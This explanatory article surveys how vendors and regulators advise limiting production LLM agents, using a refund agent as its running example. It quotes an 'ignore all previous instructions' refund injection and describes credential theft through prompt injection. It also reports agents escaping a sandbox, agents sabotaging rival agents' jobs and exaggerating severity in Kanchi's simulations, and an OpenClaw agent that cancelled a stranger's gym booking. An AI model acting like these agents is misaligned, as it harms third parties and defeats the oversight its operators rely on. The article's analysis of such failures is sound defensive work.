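# Constrained autonomy, composability and governance in production LLM agents

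## Production LLM agents and the advice to limit them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a system in which such a model chooses an action, carries it out through other software, and uses the result to choose the next action. Companies now run agents in production, where users depend on them for work such as customer support, software development and fraud review. An agent that misunderstands a customer may send money to the wrong person, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer.

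The firms that sell language models, and the cloud providers that host them, publish guides for engineers who build agents. Much of their advice falls under three principles. Constrained autonomy means the agent makes some decisions itself, within limits that others set. Composability means engineers build the system from parts with defined interfaces, so that they can combine the parts and test or replace each one separately. Governance covers who may authorise an agent's actions, who answers for them, what the system records and who can stop it.

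### How an agent works

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides an agent into a model, tools and instructions. A tool is a function or service that the model can call to read information (query a database, open a document) or to change something outside itself (send an email, update a customer record). The instructions describe, in ordinary language, the agent's job and how to do it. OpenAI suggests drafting them from a company's existing operating procedures and support scripts.

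The model in an LLM agent produces only text, some of which consists of requests to run a tool, each giving the tool's name and inputs. A surrounding program, often called the harness, reads each request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. Because the model can reach a database or mail server only through the harness, engineers can limit the agent by having the harness block certain requests.

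Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sets out the cycle in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request, together with the standing instructions, a description of each tool and the conversation so far.
2. The model replies with text, with one or more tool calls, or with both.
3. The harness runs the tools and adds their results to the conversation.
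4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model replies without calling a tool. That reply is the final answer.

Anthropic's worked example is a request to fix the failing tests in a code file. In the first turn, the model runs the tests, and three fail. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, and all three pass. The fourth turn contains only a short report, so the loop ends. Nobody told the model to read before editing or to test afterwards. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes essentially the same loop, with an extra branch where one agent passes the work to another.

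By default, the loop runs until the model stops calling tools, so builders add other stopping conditions, most often a cap on the number of turns or on spending. In the example above, a cap of two turns would have halted the agent before it edited anything. The last reply can exceed a spending cap because the harness can't determine a reply's cost until it arrives. An agent may also pause until a person approves an action, which OpenAI treats as a suspended run that later resumes from the same state.

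A refused tool call does not necessarily end the run. The model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and according to Anthropic it typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Over a long run, every instruction, tool call and result accumulates in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. When the window fills up, the harness replaces the older conversation with a summary, which may omit specific early instructions. Anthropic's remedy is to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness resends with every request.

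### One refund, handled two ways

Much of the later advice on agents draws on a distinction in *Building effective agents*, which Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote for Anthropic in December 2024. *Building effective agents* defines workflows as systems in which models and tools follow paths that programmers fixed in advance, and agents as systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use. Simon Willison welcomed the clarity in a commentary with the same title, and complained that most people who say "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition.

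A refund shows the difference. Suppose that an online shop hears from a customer who ordered a lamp and a kettle. The lamp is fine, the kettle came cracked, and she wants her money back. The shop's software can look up orders, look up shipments, issue refunds, send messages and pass a case to a member of staff. As a workflow, the system might run like this:

1. A model reads the message and sorts it into a category: refund request, delivery question or other.
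2. For a refund request, a second call to a model extracts the order number and the reason.
3. Ordinary code fetches the order and checks it against fixed rules: delivery within the past 30 days, a total under 100 dollars, no earlier refund.
4. If the order passes, the code issues the refund. If it fails any check, the code sends the case to a member of staff.
5. A model writes the reply to the customer.

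Models do the reading and writing here, while code decides whether to issue a refund. Every refund request goes through the same checks in the same order, and an engineer can test each step separately. The system can fail in cases the programmer did not foresee. For example, if a customer complains about half of her order and the rules refund only whole orders, she will also get a refund for a lamp that had nothing wrong with it, unless someone wrote a rule for her situation.

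In the agent version, the model receives the message, the shop's refund policy and all of the tools, and it decides which steps to take and in what order. It looks up the order and finds a note about a replacement, then checks the shipments and finds that a second kettle left the warehouse yesterday. It might then ask the customer whether she would rather wait for the replacement or get her money back for the kettle, and refund only the kettle if she chooses the money.

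The same freedom also allows the agent to take a series of wrong steps. If the model mistakes the replacement for a second purchase, it may refund two kettles, tell the customer so and mark the case as closed. Each step makes sense given the one before, but they all depend on the original mistake. Anthropic warns that an agent's errors can compound in this way. As a partial remedy, its guide recommends that an agent check its progress at each step against "ground truth" from its environment, such as the results of its tool calls. A coding agent can rerun the tests, but a refund agent has no equally clear check, because a refund for the wrong amount goes through just as a correct one does.

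The risk is greater when someone deliberately abuses the system. OpenAI illustrates its safety checks with a message telling the agent to ignore all previous instructions and refund 1,000 dollars. In the workflow, such a message could cause an error in the sorting step, but the code would still check the order before paying. In the agent version, the outcome depends on whether the model follows the message, unless the refund tool also has a built-in limit.

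Real systems often mix the two designs. AWS's *Agentic AI*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes agency as a spectrum and gives an example of a hybrid in which a model draws up a list of tasks, a series of agents works through it, and another model call decides whether the result is good enough or needs more tasks. The vocabulary is not settled. OpenAI uses "workflow" for any sequence of steps towards a user's goal, and so speaks of agents that execute workflows. So a shop that says it has automated its refund workflow may be running either design in Anthropic's terms.

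### What the main guides advise

Anthropic advises builders to start with the simplest solution that works and add complexity only when it demonstrably improves the outcome. For many applications, a single call to a model is enough if the prompt includes relevant documents and a few examples. Workflows suit well-defined tasks where predictability matters, while agents suit open-ended problems where builders cannot predict the number of steps or code the path in advance. Each increase in complexity usually improves performance but adds delay and expense, and using an agent requires some trust in the model's decisions. Anthropic therefore recommends extensive testing in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no real damage. It also advises caution with agent frameworks, software packages that can hide the underlying prompts and replies and so make faults harder to find.

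The same guide that advises limiting agents also names customer support as a natural fit for fairly open-ended ones, because the conversation calls for outside data and actions, and a business can measure success by whether the agent resolved the customer's problem. The evidence for the advice is not very strong. Anthropic reports that it worked with dozens of teams and that the most successful used simple, composable patterns, but it does not report how many simple systems failed or how the complex ones compared. Readers therefore have to rely on Anthropic's judgement of what made the difference.

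OpenAI writes for teams that already want to build their first agent, but still asks them to confirm that the job involves difficult judgement, rules that have become unmanageable, or large amounts of unstructured text; otherwise "a deterministic solution may suffice". Refund approval is its first example of a job that qualifies. Its main structural advice is to get as much as possible out of one agent before adding others. It recommends adding tools one at a time, and splitting the agent when its instructions fill up with conditional branches or the model keeps choosing the wrong tool. Overlap between tools matters more than their number. Some systems manage more than 15 distinct tools, while others struggle with fewer than 10 similar ones.

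OpenAI recommends starting with a simple architecture but using the most capable model for every task in the prototype, then trying smaller models to see where quality holds. It also recommends that people oversee high-stakes actions, such as large refunds, until confidence in the agent has grown. This limit is provisional, so it is a weaker commitment than it may first appear.

The most structured of the three sets of advice comes from AWS. AWS's *Design principles* belongs to its Agentic AI Lens, an extension of the Well-Architected Framework that AWS customers use to review their cloud systems. It has five principles:

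- Split the work among specialised, bounded agents with declared scope and authority, because narrow agents are easier to evaluate, secure and replace.
- Make every action traceable from end to end, so that one set of records can answer questions about cost, quality and security.
- Treat the agent's behaviour as code. Prompts, tool lists and policies go through peer review, testing and staged release, and engineers can roll them back.
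- Match human oversight to the consequences of an action, and define levels of autonomy and routes for escalation beforehand.
- Replace assumptions about what the agent will do with explicit contracts, so that what used to sit in a prompt becomes an interface that software can enforce.

The first of these is in tension with OpenAI's preference for one agent. AWS's principle favours splitting the refund system into one agent that can only read orders and another with authority to pay, while OpenAI's favours a single agent with both tools. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, part of its current documentation, warns that splitting too early creates more prompts, records and points of approval without necessarily improving anything. But it also accepts a split that isolates a capability or policy, or that makes the record of a run easier to read, and these reasons are close to AWS's own. The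 two companies differ more over the default and when to split than over the goal, and both would probably accept a separate agent for a tool that pays out money.

### Five motives

The guides recommend limits for reasons that are easy to run together, and the reasons do not all call for the same limits.

| Motive | What it asks of the refund agent | Where it weighs most |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | An engineer can find the fault when a refund goes wrong | Anthropic; OpenAI |
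| Cost | Handling a refund costs less than the refund is worth | Anthropic; AWS |
| Reliability | Similar complaints get similar outcomes, and errors come to light early | All three companies |
| Security | A hostile message cannot trigger a payment | OpenAI; AWS |
| Accountability | The shop can show who or what authorised each refund | AWS |

Anthropic's 2024 guide bases its advice mainly on simplicity, cost and reliability, and treats security chiefly as a matter of sandboxes and guardrails. OpenAI also favors simplicity but gives more attention to hostile or inappropriate input, recommending layered filters and a risk rating for each tool. It recommends human intervention largely for reliability, because people who take over early in a deployment discover failures and unusual cases, which the team uses to improve the agent.

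AWS comes closest to a full case for accountability, since traceable actions, versioned policies and declared authority all help an organisation reconstruct a decision and assign responsibility for it. AWS's *Conclusion* to the lens recommends that low-risk actions proceed automatically, medium-risk actions trigger a notification and high-risk actions wait for approval. It also recommends a fallback for every critical dependency, so that a refund system that loses its payment service can still tell customers the status of their case.

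The motives for limiting agents can conflict. Using two agents with separate permissions helps security but gives engineers more to maintain. A detailed record of every step helps establish who is responsible for a refund, but somebody has to store and read it. A second model that checks the first may improve reliability, but it adds to the cost of each case. Advice to "limit the agent" is therefore incomplete unless the adviser says which of these problems the limit addresses.

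### What has changed since 2024

The guides have changed little. Anthropic's now mentions Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, models that did not exist in December 2024, so the company has updated the examples but kept the rule about simplicity. An older PDF of OpenAI's guide, in circulation by July 2025, gives the same core advice as the current web version, and both versions suggest the older models o1 and o3-mini for drafting an agent's instructions. OpenAI's newer documentation still advises starting with one agent whenever possible.

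Anthropic has, however, revised its view of what simplicity requires. In a March 2026 post, an Anthropic engineer repeated the advice to find the simplest solution but added that every component of a harness encodes an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. The engineer had asked Claude Opus 4.5 in one sentence for a program to make retro video games, once with a single agent and once with a harness of three agents that planned, built and tested the program. The harness cost more than 20 times as much. The game from the single agent did not respond to the player, while the one from the harness was playable, though flawed.

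When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer stopped dividing the work into short stages and moved the testing agent to a single pass at the end. The tester was no longer needed for tasks the new model handled well alone, but it still helped with harder parts of the work. This is one engineer's experience with a handful of projects. The extra structure had turned a broken product into a working one, but part of it became redundant within one model release.

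Anthropic's marketing has grown more favourable to complex systems. *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later e-book for businesses, still recommends starting with single-purpose agents because they are cheaper to run and easier to debug. But it also cites internal research in which multi-agent systems outperformed single agents by 90.2 per cent on complex tasks that require work in several independent directions at once. Handling a refund hardly requires this, so the figure is of little use in deciding how to build a refund agent.

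More capable models have led Anthropic to impose firmer security limits. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes an early design in which the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials for other services. An attacker who slipped hostile instructions into the agent's input (prompt injection) only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment to get the credentials. The company's engineers moved the credentials out of reach of the environment where the code runs. For custom tools, a separate program now fetches them from a vault and makes the call on the agent's behalf. The engineers argued that the obvious alternative, giving the credentials narrower permissions, relies on an assumption about what Claude cannot do with a limited credential, and that Claude keeps getting more capable.

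Anthropic thus removed one kind of structure and hardened another on the same premise, that models improve. The two structures served different purposes. A step that catches misread orders compensates for a weakness in the model, so the shop can drop it once tests show the weakness is gone. Keeping the payment credentials away from the model protects the shop if someone deceives the agent, and a more capable agent could do more damage with those credentials.

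The companies giving this advice have also changed their products. OpenAI now offers to run the whole harness for customers through its Agents API, where a single setting turns on subagents, helpers to which the main agent delegates work. This does not contradict the advice to begin with one agent, but it makes that advice much easier to ignore. Anthropic sells a comparable hosted service, which it describes in its post on credentials.

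All three companies have a commercial interest in the designs they recommend. OpenAI's guide ends with an offer of hands-on support, and AWS's *Contributors* page credits the company's own architects and writers. The advice on simplicity still has some credibility, because a company that charges for use of its models loses revenue in the short run when it tells customers to use them less. AWS's recommendation to trace every action is more in line with its commercial interest, since AWS sells monitoring and storage.

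The guides also don't amount to three independent findings. AWS describes the core of an agent as a model with retrieval, tools and memory added, as Anthropic does, and offers Anthropic's models through its Bedrock service. The guides' agreement is good evidence of what experienced vendors tell their customers, but much weaker evidence that limited agents perform better, because none of the guides compares limited and unlimited agents across a set of deployed systems.

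## What constrained autonomy means

Constrained autonomy, also called "bounded autonomy", means letting an agent make some decisions within set limits. According to *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026), the latter term has recently spread through the industry, and MongoDB, a database company, uses it for agents that move up through graded levels of authority. Neither term makes clear what the limits apply to. For example, a shop could let its refund agent choose its own method but not issue refunds, or let it issue refunds but require it to follow a script.

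Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) separates these two kinds of limit. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), now in version 1.5, distinguishes an agent's action space from its autonomy. Action space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to act towards a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. IMDA illustrates the difference with a software engineering agent:

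| | Smaller action space | Larger action space |
|---|---|---|
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault, but cannot change files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases new features on its own |
| **Less autonomy** | Lists the files but needs approval to read one, and cannot change files or use the web | Browses the web and changes files, but only with approval at each step or by a fixed procedure |

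An agent's tool count is a poor guide to the size of its action space. IMDA points out that a computer-use agent, whose main tool is a computer with a browser, can do whatever a person could do with that computer. A refund agent with six narrow tools can do far less.

IMDA's definition refers to the tools an agent is allowed to use. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, instead counts everything the agent can reach. The two definitions match if software blocks everything the designers meant to forbid. If it doesn't, the broader definition is more useful because it includes actions nobody planned for.

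### Capability and oversight

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose that companies rate an agent's capability, meaning what it could do without restrictions, separately from the autonomy they allow it. In their framework, written at ExxonMobil, reviewers first rate the agent's technical ability on a five-level scale, which sets the maximum autonomy it can be given. They then choose an allowed level, from "hands on", where a person starts every task, to "mind off", where people only set policies. They base this choice on the risk, whether mistakes are reversible and how much responsibility the organisation will accept. Zheng and colleagues compare the agent to an employee who is fully able to do a job but still needs approval first. They applied the method to a data engineering agent already in use at the company and allowed it less autonomy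 than its technical rating would have permitted.

Oversight is harder to separate from autonomy, because IMDA treats human involvement as one of the factors that determine autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Feng, McDonald and Zhang go further and define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Their example is an agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day. They say it has low agency, because it can do so little, but high autonomy.

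The calculator agent may have very little autonomy under IMDA's definition, because it has almost nothing to decide. The definitions also disagree about the refund workflow in which code approves each payment. It is highly autonomous under the Knight definition because no staff are involved, even though the model never decides whether to pay. Asking who decides is more useful for designing limits, because a programmer can take a decision away from the model without giving it to a person. On this view, oversight reduces autonomy only where the overseer can decide something. A manager who reads the refund log on Friday oversees the agent but doesn't reduce its autonomy, because the agent has already made that week's decisions.

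*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated finance, puts the relation between ability and authority in terms of sets. Let D be the set of all actions the agent could perform. A filter of fixed prohibitions, C_F, reduces D to a permissible set D′. A second filter, A_F, removes whatever the agent's role and the current risk do not authorise. What remains is the effective decision space, the actions the agent can carry out without asking:

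EDS = A_F(C_F(D))

Suppose the shop lets its agent refund up to 100 dollars. A 40-dollar refund falls inside EDS, so the agent pays it. A 400-dollar refund falls inside D′ but outside EDS, so the agent must refer it to someone. If the shop forbids the agent to change a customer's bank details, that action falls outside D′, and no approval can make it acceptable.

In these terms, constrained autonomy requires EDS to be smaller than D but not empty. But the sets specify only which actions are available, and a script could choose among them as easily as a model could. The definition must therefore also require the model to make at least some of the choices.

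### What builders can limit

Builders can set at least eight kinds of limit:

- **Goals.** AWS's *Focus area 1*, a page of guidance on agent scope, asks what outcome the agent is responsible for and on whose behalf. "Settle this complaint under the refund policy" leaves less room than "keep the customer happy".
- **Plans.** IMDA recommends that the agent follow a standard operating procedure for routine work, so that it does not invent every step.
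- **Tools.** A coding assistant with a curated set of up-to-date documentation may not need a general web search.
- **Data.** The refund agent can read the orders of the customer it is serving and nobody else's.
- **Spending.** This covers both what the agent pays out and what it costs to run. Computer Weekly quotes Neha Rungta of AWS asking how large a refund a company would let a support agent make alone: "Would it be $100? $200?"
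- **Number of steps.** The harness stops the agent after a set number of turns.
- **Running time.** IMDA advises that an agent's authorisation should normally expire after a set time or at the end of a session.
- **Power to create further agents.** *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reserves this power for the highest of its five levels, above the power to act alone.

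Limits on goals and plans mainly reduce autonomy, while limits on tools and data mainly reduce the action space. Caps on steps, time and running costs restrict how much the agent can do in total, without reducing either its autonomy or its action space. An agent capped at ten steps can still take the worst available step first.

Products already offer many of these settings. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent controls, lists command blocklists in Claude Code, a default in OpenAI's Codex that turns off network access, and repository permissions in the coding agent Devin.

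The limits can vary. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends narrowing an agent's authority as the evidence behind its decisions gets weaker. For example, a refund agent might pay immediately when the shipping record confirms a breakage, but refer the case to staff when the only evidence is a blurred photograph.

### The scales in use

Graded scales of automation are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote control of undersea equipment, and mentions the levels of driving automation as a later example. For LLM agents, ARC adopts the five levels from the Knight essay, which describe the role left to the user. IMDA's framework has four levels of human involvement and cites the same essay.

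| Role of the user (Knight) | What happens with a refund | Nearest level in Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A member of staff works through the case and asks the agent for help | Agent proposes, human operates |
| Collaborator | Staff and agent share the work, and staff can take over at any point | Agent and human collaborate |
| Consultant | The agent runs the case and asks staff for advice along the way | None |
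| Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or wants to make a large payment | Agent operates, human approves |
| Observer | The agent handles everything, and staff can only read the log or switch it off | Agent operates, human observes |

The match is loose. At IMDA's lowest level a person approves every action, while the essay's operator also does the planning.

AWS's Agentic AI Lens sorts agents by their job into four levels: observer, assistant, autonomous and orchestrator. In *Focus area 1*, an observer agent reports what it finds, such as changes in how the public sees a brand. An assistant agent supports a person's decision, an autonomous agent acts within set boundaries, and an orchestrator agent coordinates other agents. The page adds a fifth stage, the innovator agent, which proposes things like new business models.

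The word "observer" therefore appears at opposite ends of two scales. In AWS's scale, the agent observes and has the least independence, while in the Knight essay's, the user observes and the agent has the most. A company that approves "observer-level" agents without naming the scale could be authorising either the least or the most independent agents.

AWS's upper levels do not measure independence very well either. An orchestrator is defined by its role of coordinating other agents, and it might still need a person's approval for every task it assigns. An innovator agent that only writes proposals could have a smaller action space than the refund agent. Autonomy, complexity and business impact need not rise together, although *Focus area 1* treats them as if they do.

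### What a single scale hides

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* defines agency as the scope of actions a system may take and autonomy as its freedom to act without human intervention, much as IMDA does. It notes that an agent might have high agency and low autonomy, or the reverse. But its four scopes have no place for such agents, because agency and autonomy always rise together, from none of either to full levels of both.

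The example is an agent that arranges meetings. In Scope 1 it looks for free times and a person books the meeting. In Scope 2 it proposes a time and books it after the person agrees. In Scope 3 it books the best slot without asking for approval. In Scope 4 it sees from the summary of an earlier meeting that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books the session although nobody asked it to. These are plausible stages in one product's development, but an agent that plans its own steps and can only read calendars fits none of them, because Scope 1 excludes dynamic planning and agents in Scope 3 are expected to be able to make changes.

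The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* replaces the ladder with a grid. One axis is whether an agent can read data, write it or both, and the other is how much people supervise its decisions. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* calls its own five-level scale a simplification for executives and recommends a profile with eight entries, including the size of the decisions, their reversibility, the sensitivity of the data and the delay before a person can intervene.

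A longer profile also has drawbacks. Zheng and colleagues argue for a small number of levels because lawyers, risk managers and engineers all have to use them, and people ignore or misapply a system they find too complicated. This is a fair argument for using a scale to decide which agents need closer review, but a weaker one for using the level to describe the agent.

Giving an agent a single autonomy level also hides differences among its actions. Dayos, an automation company whose case study appears in IMDA's framework, sets autonomy by type of request. Its IT support agent handles password resets without an engineer. It can diagnose a failed connection between systems, but an engineer must approve the repair. It does not handle security changes. The company says these three tiers account for 60, 30 and 10 per cent of its tickets, so any single level would be wrong for a large share of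 the agent's work.

A scale that measures only one thing may still be a poor guide to risk. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* concedes that an agent that can earn money alone poses similar risks to one that needs a user's simple approval to do so. Its proposed test of autonomy would also partly measure capability, which the essay treats as separate. Evaluators first run the agent without help, then add user involvement until it reaches a chosen success rate. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed, and a weak agent would need more than a strong one.

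### Four hard cases

Suppose the shop has an analyst agent that can investigate refund patterns by any method but cannot change any record. It has high autonomy and a small action space, so it counts as constrained even though nobody limits its reasoning. By contrast, the fixed refund workflow can send money from the shop's account, but code makes every decision that matters. Because no model chooses the actions, the workflow fails the second condition in the definition and is automation with limits rather than constrained autonomy.

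That classification does not make the workflow safer. In IMDA's account of risk, autonomy affects how likely an error is, while the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions affect how much damage an error does. The workflow's mistakes do more damage than the analyst's, though the analyst may make more of them. AWS's guidance puts any system in Scope 3 or higher if it can change something without a person approving that specific action. The workflow meets this test, yet it also follows the predetermined path that defines Scope 1. The analyst can also cause harm if it can search the web, because it can put a customer's details into a query.

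An agent in an isolated test environment may choose its own steps, run any code and delete every file it finds. According to the Knight essay, even the highest level of autonomy it defines may be justified there. The agent's autonomy is still constrained, but only by the boundary of the environment, so the constraint works only if the agent can't get past that boundary.

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) describes two failures disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI reported that models had escaped an isolated test environment and accessed the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude models in security tests had compromised three outside organisations, wrongly believing that everything they could access was part of the exercise. In both cases, the agents could do more than their designers intended.

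The shop might limit its agent only through the prompt, giving it an unrestricted payment tool and instructing it never to refund more than 100 dollars. Under IMDA's definition, this instruction reduces the agent's autonomy, because autonomy depends partly on instructions. But the action space is unchanged, since the tool would still pay 10,000 dollars. IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" such limits, and prefers controls that make the forbidden action impossible. AWS adds that agents are valuable because they adapt to new situations, and that relying on prompts alone to constrain them works against this.

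Kanchi tested how well models keep to a boundary that exists only in writing. Two agents on the same model each had to prepare a software release before a deadline. A written record assigned each agent its own release, but each agent's account also let it cancel the other's jobs. Kanchi varied whether the agents were competing, whether the list of possible actions included one against the other agent, and whether the list stated what that action would achieve. Kanchi ran each combination 52 times on each of three models.

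No agent interfered when the hostile action was missing from the list, even though the tool for it was always available. When all three factors were present, GLM-5 interfered in 18 of the 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 52. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had the same opportunity in 100 runs and never interfered. The reasons they gave were mostly about harm to the other agent rather than the limits of their assignment.

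These simulations were designed to make interfering advantageous, so the rates do not predict how often agents overstep in ordinary work. The results do show that the strength of a written limit can change with the model and with how the software presents the options. A team that relies on a written limit would have to test it again after changing either. An agent limited only by its prompt has constrained autonomy in a weak sense, because the limit holds only if the model follows it.

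**Ten steps, each of which can start another agent.** A cap of ten steps seems to guarantee a short run. If the cap applies to each agent separately, however, the first agent can use its ten steps to start ten helpers, which can start a hundred more. With a cap of *s* steps per agent and *d* generations of helpers, the possible total is

s + s² + … + s^(d+1)

If each agent is capped at ten steps and can use every step to create a helper with its own ten-step cap, the system can take up to 110 steps with one generation of helpers and 1,110 with two. With no limit on generations, the total has no upper bound. The cap limits the system's total work only if all the agents share it, or if the builder also limits their ability to create more agents.

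Permissions can grow in the same way. An agent's action space has to include that of every agent it can create or direct. If an agent cannot make payments but can start a helper that does, payments are in its action space. *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done* (2026) includes limits on delegation in its definition of a bounded system, so that permissions cannot widen unnoticed as agents pass work along. IMDA recommends that authorisations be non-transferable, but notes that current identity systems work poorly when agents start several agents of their own.

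### The waiting list

On 11 August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, published a notice about an agent that had removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. The notice relies on an ABC News report from the day before. A user named Andrew ran OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on one of Anthropic's Claude models. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, he asked the agent to book his morning workouts, and it bypassed the gym's restrictions and reserved classes months in advance.

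Andrew then asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for a class, where he was fourth. The agent cancelled the booking of the person in first place. It explained in a message, reproduced in Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026), that the system had "zero authorization checks on cancelling other people's reservations" and that Andrew was now third. When he asked it to restore the other customer, it replied that it couldn't.

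The account comes from Andrew himself, who works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age reports considerable public scepticism about it. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told the magazine that the latest models from leading laboratories usually refuse to do such things. ASD nevertheless used the case to illustrate specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves its objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intent.

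A permission check could have prevented the cancellation, but several common ones would not have. The simplest fix was for the gym's software to confirm that each cancellation came from the member who made the booking. That would have stopped any agent, and any human member who discovered the same flaw, but Andrew had no control over the gym's software.

The usual rule for agents would not have prevented the cancellation. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* states that an agent acting for a user must stay within that user's permissions, and IMDA gives similar advice. The booking system would apparently have accepted the same request from Andrew, so the agent stayed within his permissions. Kanchi's distinction between technical permission and assigned work fits this case, because the software permitted the cancellation but nobody had given the agent the job of managing other people's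 bookings.

If the agent could have reached the gym only through a function that books classes for Andrew or cancels his own bookings, cancelling the stranger's place would have been outside its action space. Restricting the agent to booking and cancelling in general would not have been enough, because the limit has to specify whose bookings. Kanchi argues that companies cannot tailor permissions to each task at scale, since assignments change hourly and access rules change slowly. Tailoring them to one man's gym classes would be feasible, though he would lose some of the convenience of an assistant that can use any website.

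ASD recommends that people review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where third-party services are involved. If the agent had asked Andrew to approve the cancellation, he could have refused. ASD also advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but that advice would have been less useful here because booking a gym class looks low-risk.

The classes booked months ahead are harder to catch. The agent made those bookings for Andrew, so an ownership check would have passed them, even though they may have taken places from other members. Kanchi found the same gap in a second simulation, where two agents competed for help with security incidents. Software that blocked each agent from touching the other's incident cut avoidable missed deadlines from 14 or 15 in 40 runs to at most one. But an agent could still get ahead by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, and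 neither of the defences Kanchi tested detected that.

Andrew's tool would have needed a rule about dates as well as ownership to stop the advance bookings. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that the gym displayed its booking limits on the website but did not enforce them in the underlying system. Somebody would have had to read the limit on the website and write it into the tool.

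## How much independence deployed agents have

Most business agents that researchers have studied have much less freedom than Andrew's gym assistant. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2026) combined interviews with a survey to find out how companies build the agents they deploy.

The researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Fourteen of the teams' systems were in full production and six were in a final pilot. Each interview lasted 30 to 90 minutes. At least three researchers independently sorted the notes into themes, then resolved their disagreements.

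The survey had 47 questions and drew 306 responses from people who build agents. The main results cover the 86 respondents whose systems were in production or a pilot. Every question was optional, so fewer than 86 people answered each one. Sixty reported how many steps their agent could take alone, and 31 reported how they checked its quality.

### Ten steps or fewer

Pan and colleagues asked how many steps or cycles a system can carry out before it needs user input. A step is a single action, such as calling the model or a tool.

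| Steps before user input | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Four or fewer | 28 | 47% |
| Five to ten | 13 | 22% |
| Tens | 10 | 17% |
| Hundreds or more | 5 | 8% |
| No limit | 4 | 7% |

The figure in the "hundreds or more" row is the remainder after subtracting the shares that the paper reports. Of the 60 systems, 68 per cent ran at most ten steps, and 47 per cent ran fewer than five. Even if the 60 were a random sample, the margin of error for the 68 per cent figure would run from about 57 to 80 per cent.

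An agent may stop after three steps because its builders make it wait for approval or because it has finished. A refund agent that looks up an order, replies and waits for the customer's next message would fall into the lowest group either way. Pan and colleagues report that teams deliberately cap steps to keep agents reliable and to control time and cost, but the teams also named the complexity of the problem as a factor. The 68 per cent is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many of these agents return to a user quickly, but it probably overestimates how many would carry on if nobody had limited them.

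The "user" in the question could also be another program, but this matters little because about 93 per cent of the deployed systems mainly served people. More than half served the company's own employees.

When Pan and colleagues included prototypes and research systems, the answers shifted towards longer runs. They take this to mean that teams tighten limits as they move agents into production. It could also mean that agents designed for long runs reach production less often.

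### How the interviewed teams limited their agents

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used a predefined sequence of stages. One insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model makes decisions within each stage, such as whether a case needs a person's attention, but it can't change the order of the stages or what each must produce. In Anthropic's terms, this form of constrained autonomy is a workflow with small agents inside it.

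Only one team let its agent explore without such a structure. The agent ran entirely in a sandbox, with no direct contact with the production system, and its final output had to pass strict automated tests. It resembles a code migration agent that Pan and colleagues mention elsewhere in the paper. That agent writes and tests its changes in a copy of the real environment, and software verifies the code before it goes into the real system.

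Under this arrangement, the team does not have to trust each step if the final check catches bad results. It suits code, which a team can test before release. It would suit the shop's refund agent less well, because a refund inside a sandbox does not reach the customer.

The interviewees described four other ways of containing agents, or variations on this one, when asked about security:

- **Read-only access.** Six teams prevented their agents from changing anything. One such agent diagnoses faults in running software, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, and engineers decide what to do.
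- **Sandboxes and simulations.** Three teams kept their agents away from live systems, including the team with the code migration agent.
- **Wrapper interfaces.** One team put its own layer of functions around its production tools. The agent can call only those functions and does not see how the tools work internally.
- **The user's permissions.** One team gave its agent the same access rights as the person using it. The team said that this remained difficult, because the agent could get around the restrictions when tools and documents had conflicting permissions. For example, an employee who cannot open a salary file might still learn its contents through a search tool that can read everything.

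A read-only agent could still run for hundreds of steps and could reveal what it reads. Of the 29 respondents who described their data, 69 per cent said their system retrieves confidential or sensitive information.

Some teams also relied on instructions to limit their agents. Pan and colleagues write that organisations restrict agents through prompts and a limited set of tools, but do not give a figure for each. A survey answer of "ten steps or fewer" could therefore describe either a limit enforced by the harness or an instruction in the prompt.

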